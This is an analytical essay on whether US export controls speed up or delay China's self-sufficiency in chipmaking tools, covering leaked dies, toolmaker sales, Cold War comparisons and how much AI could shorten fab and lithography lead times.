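Export controls probably both delay self-sufficiency and speed it up. They have limited how many AI chips China can make for now, but they have also pushed Chinese fabs to buy Chinese tools sooner than they otherwise would have. This push has helped most with etching and cleaning machines. There is little sign that it has sped up the development of Chinese lithography scanners.

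### The two arguments

A fab that can buy a proven American etching machine has little reason to risk its wafers on a Chinese one. Without customers, the Chinese toolmaker can't find and fix the faults that only appear in production. Once the United States bans exports of the American machine, the fab has to help its local supplier improve, and the government has a stronger reason to pay for the work. In Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a former employee of the Chinese toolmaker Naura says SMIC "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the US restrictions of 2023 left Chinese fabs with no choice.

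*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire because the rival innovates faster, while lax ones are easy to evade. The model does not show whether current controls are strict enough to backfire.

The opposing argument is that China had decided to replace foreign tools long before 2022, so controls could add little to its determination. But controls can take away the machines its engineers learn on. Chinese fabs gain experience by making chips with foreign tools, and Chinese toolmakers study those tools and test their own beside them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on tool sales to China by the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that steep limits on sales wouldn't change Beijing's goals and that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can absorb.

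The committee wants much tighter controls, so it has a reason to play down their side effects. But Chinese state media agree on this point. Industry observers quoted by Ma in the *Global Times* say the replacement of foreign chips is irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, tighter controls can't speed up the replacement much more.

### What changed after October 2022?

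China aimed for self-sufficiency in chips before the export controls began. A 2015 government roadmap set targets for producing immersion DUV scanners domestically by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. The state's main chip investment fund, the Big Fund, raised $52 billion in two rounds, in 2014 and 2019. The House committee estimates that the state provided another $73 billion directly between 2014 and 2021. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts public funding for the whole drive at about $150 billion.

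The United States had already restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so some of the spending before the October 2022 controls was a response to those earlier restrictions. The 2014 fund and the 2015 roadmap were not responses to controls.

After 2022, the Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose much faster:

| Year | Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market | Source |
|---|---|---|
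| 2020 | 6% | House Select Committee |
| 2022 | about 10% | Tom's Hardware |
| 2023 | 14% | House Select Committee |
| 2025 | 35% | Tom's Hardware |

The two sources may not count the same things, but an increase in the annual gain from 2 percentage points to about 10 is too large to ignore. Stockpiling could explain part of it. According to Tom's Hardware, China spent a record $49.5 billion on fab tools in 2024 and less in 2025. If fabs bought fewer foreign machines in 2025 because they had already stocked up, Chinese toolmakers' share would have risen even if their sales had not.

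Naura's accounts show no sudden acceleration in growth. If its last quarter of 2025 matched the average of the first three, its revenue grew by about 43% a year from 2020 to 2025. In the first half of 2025 it grew by 30%, though a company six times its 2020 size can hardly keep growing at the same rate. AMEC, a smaller rival, grew by 44% in that half-year. The five largest foreign toolmakers also grew in China, selling $38 billion of equipment and services there in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Chinese toolmakers' growth therefore came partly from an expanding market, and not only from customers that foreign companies had lost.

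China's 50% purchase rule is weakest for the fabs that make AI chips. Reuters reports that officials, who haven't published the rule, usually reject applications for new or larger fabs that fall short of it. But they relax it for advanced production lines, where some of the tools needed aren't yet made in China.

Several of these facts fit both arguments:

| Fact | If controls speed up self-sufficiency | If controls delay it |
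|---|---|---|
| The Big Fund's third round, in 2024, raised about $48 billion, nearly as much as the first two together | Controls made Beijing spend more | Rounds came every five years, so one was due |
| Chinese fabs bought a record $49.5 billion of tools in 2024 | Fear of new bans made them expand early | They still depended on foreign tools, which took most of the money |
| New fabs have to buy half of their tools at home | Fabs accept the rule because they no longer trust foreign supplies | Beijing wanted this anyway and could have ordered it without any controls |

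The best evidence that controls speed up Chinese toolmaking comes from etching. Naura developed its own electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place during processing, to replace worn parts in machines that the American company Lam Research could no longer service. By late 2025, Naura was testing its etching tools on SMIC's 7 nm line, soon after getting them to work at 14 nm. One of Reuters' sources credited the purchase rule for this progress, but fabs would probably have resisted that rule more if they could have relied on American suppliers.

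In lithography, the evidence suggests that export controls have not greatly sped up self-sufficiency. Chinese immersion scanners reportedly reached low-volume production only in 2026, a year after the roadmap's target, and Chinese EUV scanners will probably miss their 2030 target by several years. Official targets are often optimistic, so these delays don't prove that controls slowed the work. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, but most of these must have been for parts. The orders averaged about 2 million yuan ($290,000), while SMEE's contract for one older type of scanner was worth about 110 million yuan.

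### How much of the progress came from leaks?

Both arguments treat China's progress since 2022 as a response to denial, but China could still get a great deal from abroad.

The largest known leak of logic dies ran through Sophgo, a Chinese company that ordered wafers from TSMC. Sophgo's design matched a die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* quotes an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, that TSMC made nearly 3 million of these dies and that most of them likely ended up with Huawei. Patel and Kourabi estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million.

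That would have been enough for every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and Kourabi count 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs. For 2025 they count 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so if all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the total is

$$507{,}000 + 152{,}000 + 2 \times 653{,}000 \approx 1.97 \text{ million dies}$$

or about 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. SMIC made some of the dies that Huawei used, but Huawei's shipments in those years are very weak evidence of how many it could make. The US government estimated that Huawei would manufacture no more than 200,000 Ascends domestically in 2025. Patel and Kourabi think this is far too low. It would be consistent with their own total, though, if about three-quarters of that year's chips contained TSMC dies.

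Without these dies or its stockpile of foreign memory, Huawei could have shipped hardly any of its HBM-equipped chips before 2026. Patel and Kourabi also estimated that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese memory, but could make more than 5 million if it had memory for every logic die. The 5 million figure is probably too high. Even at the 40% yield reported for the 910C, that many chips would take roughly 25,000 wafers a month, more than *Nikkei*'s estimate of China's entire advanced output. But the memory shortage would still be severe if the true figure were 1 million.

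Tools leaked in larger amounts, mostly without anyone breaking the law. The House committee gives figures for the five biggest foreign toolmakers:

| Sales | Amount |
|---|---|
| All five toolmakers to China, 2024 | $38 billion |
| Part of this sold to companies already on a US restricted list | $5.0 billion |
| Lam Research alone, 2024, to companies on the lists by February 2025 | $3.7 billion |

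ASML and Tokyo Electron accounted for $4.2 billion of the $5.0 billion, since they usually don't need an American licence. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to companies already on the lists fell by 56%, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled. American officials also approved many sales. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and got 110.

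Listing a company also doesn't stop another from taking its place. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that newer companies, some of them linked to Huawei, were buying in place of the listed ones. It doesn't accuse Lam of breaking the law.

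Proven illegal sales are tiny by comparison. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes 56 unlawful shipments worth about $126 million, or about 0.3% of what the five toolmakers sold to China in 2024.

Chinese companies also took advantage of other countries' delays in matching American export controls. Patel and Kourabi say Japan and the Netherlands often adopted matching rules six months late or never, which left time for rush orders. China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's newest models, Chinese orders nearly tripled for the older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7 nm-class chips.

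*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes similar stockpiling of AI chips, as well as purchases through unlisted subsidiaries, and calls hardware controls futile. Its main example is a large language model that China's Tencent trained on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that was legal to export at the time. This is good evidence that Chinese companies can do a lot with permitted foreign chips, but it has little bearing on whether China can make its own.

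China's record since 2022 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under full denial. SMIC was already shipping 7 nm-class chips in 2022, so a complete ban on new tools that October wouldn't have forced it back to older processes immediately, but it would have stopped most of the later expansion. The five toolmakers' sales to China equalled about three-quarters of the country's tool purchases in 2024, though the two totals don't cover exactly the same things. Without those companies, Chinese fabs could have installed at most about a quarter as much equipment. Even that figure overstates how much advanced capacity they could have added, because a new advanced line can't run without immersion scanners, however many etching machines it has.

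A complete export ban would have hurt Chinese toolmakers too. Naura can test an etching machine at SMIC only because the rest of the production line works, and most of that line is foreign. Partial controls may therefore have suited Naura better than free trade or a complete ban, since its customers needed a local supplier but could still run their fabs.

### Do controls ever preserve a lead for long?

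Del Sozzo and colleagues see little historical or current evidence that export controls create a lasting performance gap. Their main historical example is Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the first industrial revolution. Rival industries still developed in the United States and continental Europe, and Britain abolished the restrictions in the mid-nineteenth century.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds two American examples. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through publications and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The possibility of losing access to the American satellite navigation system was enough to make others build their own. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars.

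These examples are weak evidence about EUV lithography. Anyone can copy software almost for free, and several countries already knew how to build satellites. But not even Nikon or Canon, which could buy parts that China can't, sells an EUV scanner, so ASML would have a long lead even without export controls. The navigation systems are better evidence that the threat of denial can be enough to start a replacement programme. If it is, relaxing the controls now probably wouldn't end China's programme.

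*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) finds that Chinese patents draw much more on China's own science than they used to, in nearly every technology area it covers, and concludes that American leverage is fading. This is a good argument against restricting scientific exchange. It is less relevant to controls on machines, because an engineer can understand the physics of a lithography scanner and still be unable to make its mirrors.

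Cold War controls on computing are a closer comparison. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through a committee, CoCom. The Soviet Union stayed behind in computing throughout. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (March 1985) estimated that it was four to six years behind in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks, and predicted that it would fall further behind. Those figures compare when similar products first appeared. Counting quality and production volume would have added at least several years.

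Soviet chipmaking stayed behind, but export controls may not have been the main reason. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, cites a 1986 CIA estimate that it was eight to nine years behind. The agency thought export controls were only "possibly" a factor and blamed poor production and management more. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, but the gap never closed.

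*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reports a Pentagon calculation that Soviet purchases and theft of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. If that is right, access to the technology mattered. The official who ran the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years, though he had an interest in finding that they worked.

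One Soviet factory shows why access to foreign technology wasn't enough. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an early type of computer memory. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Japanese company also stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976, so the Soviet Union had bought a technology that was already becoming obsolete.

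China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using what it buys. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that China learned from foreign companies in solar cells and lithium-ion batteries, then overtook them, and now supplies about 80% of the world's exported solar cells and of its lithium-ion batteries. Levin and colleagues argued in April 2023 that China shared some of the Soviet Union's organisational problems. A few months later, Huawei released its first phone with a 7 nm-class chip from SMIC.

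China also has the production volume that Soviet chipmakers lacked. The CIA suspected that Soviet factories made 100 to 1,000 times fewer microprocessors than the West, and noted that such low volume could slow improvements in yield. SMIC can learn how to raise its yield from making tens of millions of phone chips. The Soviet Union was also short of good materials, managers and customers, while China's worst shortages are in a few machines and components. China's lag is therefore less likely to persist once it can make those machines and components itself.

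## Could AI shorten these lead times?

Most of China's delay comes from processing wafers, construction and making rare parts. AI can speed these up much less than it can speed up the work chip engineers do at a computer. Even if AI did all the engineers' thinking instantly, most of the delay would remain unless AI also changed how fabs run experiments and how suppliers work.

### What limits each step

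Some steps are slow because people have to solve a problem, others because a physical process takes time or because few companies can make a part. Many steps are slow for more than one of these reasons. A Samsung engineer who builds AI systems for an American fab writes in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that assembling an EUV scanner takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation.

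| Step | Main limit | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Thinking | Write, check and lay out circuits | Making test chips |
| Process recipes, defect analysis | Thinking and wafer runs | Choose experiments, trace faults | About three months per full wafer run |
| Fab construction | Physical work | Prepare drawings, permits and schedules | 13 to 24 months of building |
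| Scanner production | Physical work and suppliers | Improve the design and control software | Seven to nine months of assembly and installation |
| Mirrors, lasers, resists | Few capable suppliers | Suggest designs and materials | Making parts and testing how long they last |

AI might partly ease a shortage of suppliers. It might help a Chinese company work out how to make EUV mirrors, for example, but the company would still have to make and test them.

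### Ten rounds of yield learning

Raising yields combines thinking with waiting, because engineers study one batch of wafers before changing the process for the next. Suppose each loop takes three months in the fab and one month of analysis. Ten loops then take

$$10 \times (3 + 1) = 40 \text{ months}$$

If AI removed the analysis time completely, the total would fall by a quarter, from 40 months to 30. AI that did the analysis ten times as fast would cut the total to 31 months, so any further speedup would save at most one more month. If SMIC needed two to three years to get dependable yields with EUV, cutting that time by a quarter would save six to nine months.

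AI could save more time by reducing the number of loops or the time each wafer spends in the fab. The table shows some hypothetical cases.

| Change | Loops | Months per loop | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| No analysis time | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| No analysis time, and simulation replaces three loops | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| No analysis time, and wafers take two months | 10 | 2 | 20 |
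| No analysis time, and parallel experiments double the progress per loop | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| All of these | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The last row is five times as fast as the first, so the case for a fixed physical limit is weaker than the simple calculation suggests. Getting all of these gains at once would be hard, though.

Wafers spend part of their time in the fab waiting for a machine to become available. Better scheduling could shorten the wait. A fab can also move test wafers to the front of each queue, though this delays the wafers it sells.

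Running more experiments in parallel has diminishing returns because some repeat each other and others depend on results that aren't in yet. Economists model this by raising the amount of research labour to a power λ of at most 1 (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). If the same rule applied to test wafers and λ were 0.5, a fab would have to run four times as many to double its progress per loop. SMIC's fabs are already nearly full, so the extra test wafers would displace chips that customers are waiting for.

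Simulation is the most uncertain way AI could shorten lead times. The Samsung engineer points out that a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and that some faults appear only when a fab runs about 1,000 wafers a day. The fab's sensors may also fail to record the data AI would need to explain a fault. Still, a simulation that can't predict yields exactly could be useful if it ruled out enough bad ideas to avoid some of the loops.

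### What AI has done so far

The strongest evidence comes from chip design. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, which arranges blocks of circuits, has produced layouts for three generations of Google's own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. Synopsys says customers have sent more than 100 designs to fabs after using its DSO.ai tool, which searches for better design settings. These are commercial products, so AI is clearly useful here. But "superhuman" is DeepMind's own description of its layouts, and a Berkeley researcher told Tom's Hardware that people still provide a lot of guidance.

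AI agents have begun to do whole chip designs. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe in *Design Conductor 2.0* how an agent built by their company, Verkor, designed a small accelerator in 80 hours from a short written request. They say a normal chip project takes 18 to 36 months and costs over $400 million. The comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because its design would cover only about 5.7 square millimetres on a 16 nm-class process, while the Ascend 950's logic die covers about 400 square millimetres on a much denser process. Verkor laid the design out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, and didn't have it manufactured. The company also had too few simulation servers to test the design with more than 64 tokens of context.

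The agent has improved quickly, though. In December 2025, an earlier version took 12 hours to design a simple processor, which Verkor compared in performance to a 2011 laptop chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec*. Verkor says the new version can handle tasks 80 times as large.

In August 2026 another startup, Architect Labs, announced that its AI had designed and checked an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, after two people wrote the specification. It too runs on an FPGA. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

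An academic test gave less impressive results. In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (2026), Deng, Chen and colleagues asked agents to take a small open-source processor from code to finished layout with commercial software. They tried three kinds of agent and four AI models. Specialised instructions helped the agents understand single tasks but didn't make them finish the whole job reliably. Many failures came from commands that worked only in certain versions or modes of the software. These problems look fixable, so the test is better evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026 than of what they will be able to do in 2028.

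Better chip design can get more chips out of each SMIC wafer, though faster design doesn't give SMIC more wafers. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, shrinking the Ascend 950's logic die by 5% would raise the number of working dies per wafer from 62 to about 69. Nvidia reports larger savings for some individual circuit blocks. One of its AI agents made certain 2 nm cells up to 19.4% smaller than another AI method did, but they weren't compared with human designs. Another agent writes the code that checks a layout against a fab's rules. Nvidia says writing the code took about four minutes per rule instead of weeks.

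Evidence from inside fabs comes mostly from suppliers. Nvidia (2026) announced in June that TSMC was using its chips and software for several jobs:

- Computational lithography, which works out how to distort the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly, improved by 20% to 50% in cost-effectiveness or turnaround time.
- Chemistry simulations for new materials ran 50 times as fast on average.
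- Machine learning on hundreds of thousands of process settings reduced variation between wafers, by an amount Nvidia didn't give.
- Image recognition got better at finding tiny defects, again without a figure.

In 2024 Nvidia advertised a 60-fold speed-up for computational lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's generative AI tool delivers a radical 60X performance boost for chipmakers* (2024). That figure measures computing speed, while the 20% to 50% figure is closer to what a chipmaker gains in time or money. The 50-fold figure for chemistry needs similar caution, because engineers still have to make a promising material and test it on wafers.

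In its announcement, Nvidia doesn't say how many months TSMC saves in bringing a new process to volume production. In July, when TSMC was already using these tools, Wei estimated that bringing a process into production takes five to seven years.

### Could AI-driven growth get round the physical limits?

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving AI software, improving chip technology and producing more chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software because developers can put a better AI system to work almost at once. They write that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

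Some economic models still produce very fast growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors is automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. Nobody expects infinite growth, but the result suggests that AI could have a large effect without automating much hardware research.

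Ord thinks models that treat progress as continuous make such an outcome look too easy. In reality, each improvement has to complete a feedback loop before it can contribute to the next one. If the loop has a minimum length, growth can be extremely fast but not infinite.

An old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, shows the difference. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI does all the research behind this. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as long:

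$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After four years, computers would be infinitely fast. But if making a new generation of chips always takes at least a year, there would be nine doublings in ten years, a 512-fold gain, compared with 32-fold without AI. So a physical limit can rule out infinite speed and still allow enormous growth. A year is very optimistic, though, given how long TSMC needs for each new process.

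*The AI industrial explosion* (2026) considers how fast factories and machines could reproduce themselves if robots and AI did all the work. Using American data on 398 industries, it calculates that such an economy could double in about a year with today's technology. The paper allows for construction delays and suggests that robots working around the clock could put up factory buildings in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but Kajima needed about 20 months for TSMC's building in Kumamoto, and chipmaking tools take longer to obtain than most factory equipment.

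Readers of the essay objected that advanced chips could be the bottleneck. The author replied that these chips are a small share of all physical capital and that a larger industry can compensate for long lead times, but admitted not having studied this in detail. The objection is a good one, because a cheap component can hold up everything that needs it, and an average over 398 industries would hide a shortage of EUV mirrors.

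The Samsung engineer expects much less. Even with AI doing all office work at ten times human speed, and possibly with capable humanoid robots, the engineer expects the growth of advanced chip capacity to rise only from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years. At those rates, capacity doubles in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The engineer calls the estimate a guess and says it would change if, for example, ASML went from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. The forecast covers only factory capacity. AI computing power has grown far faster because designers keep improving the chips and AI takes a growing share of the wafers.

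*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents the bottleneck as an extra cost of expanding quickly. In the model, expanding twice as fast multiplies that extra cost by 4 for ordinary capital and by 16 for AI computing capacity. The steeper increase for computing capacity is an assumption based on the complexity of the chip supply chain.

These forecasts cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Samsung engineer considers the next few years, with today's suppliers. *The AI industrial explosion* describes an economy that has already reorganised itself around heavy industry, which would take several years. The engineer's assumptions are more realistic for the fabs and memory lines that China plans to finish by about 2031. EUV could take long enough for the paper's scenario to matter.

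### Would AI help the leader or the follower more?

AI workers run on chips, so the country with more computing power can run more of them. If both countries had equally efficient software and the United States had five times as much computing power, it could run five times as many AI engineers, but its advantage in speed would be smaller. The AI Futures Project estimates that 1,000 times as much research talent would speed up AI research only 25-fold, because researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. If the same relationship held for smaller differences, five times the talent would make progress about 2.1 times as fast.

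In a fab, the advantage could be even smaller, because the physical limits that slow everyone down also reduce the value of having more AI labour. In the example of ten loops, a leader whose AI analyses results instantly needs 30 months, and a follower whose AI is ten times as fast as people needs 31.

China can also give its AI better-defined problems, because it is copying designs that already work, while ASML and TSMC have to find out what will work next. AI may therefore save China whole rounds of experiments. But TSMC has more wafers to experiment on, and ASML can test new parts on scanners that already work. AI will also help Nvidia design better chips, so AI could shorten China's lead times without narrowing the compute gap.

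### Chip lead times and AI forecasts

If the faster forecasts of AI progress are right, AI will transform research before China can close much of the compute gap. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027–2028, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A Chinese fab approved in January 2027 would reach full output between 2030 and 2032, domestic HBM will probably stay scarce until about 2029, and production EUV scanners are unlikely before the early 2030s. AI that can do such research would arrive too late to save much time on memory lines and fabs already under construction, but early enough to help with much of the work on EUV. If progress is slower and the crucial period comes in the 2030s, China could have far more of its own chips, and the AI Futures Project agrees that it would be in a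 strong position.
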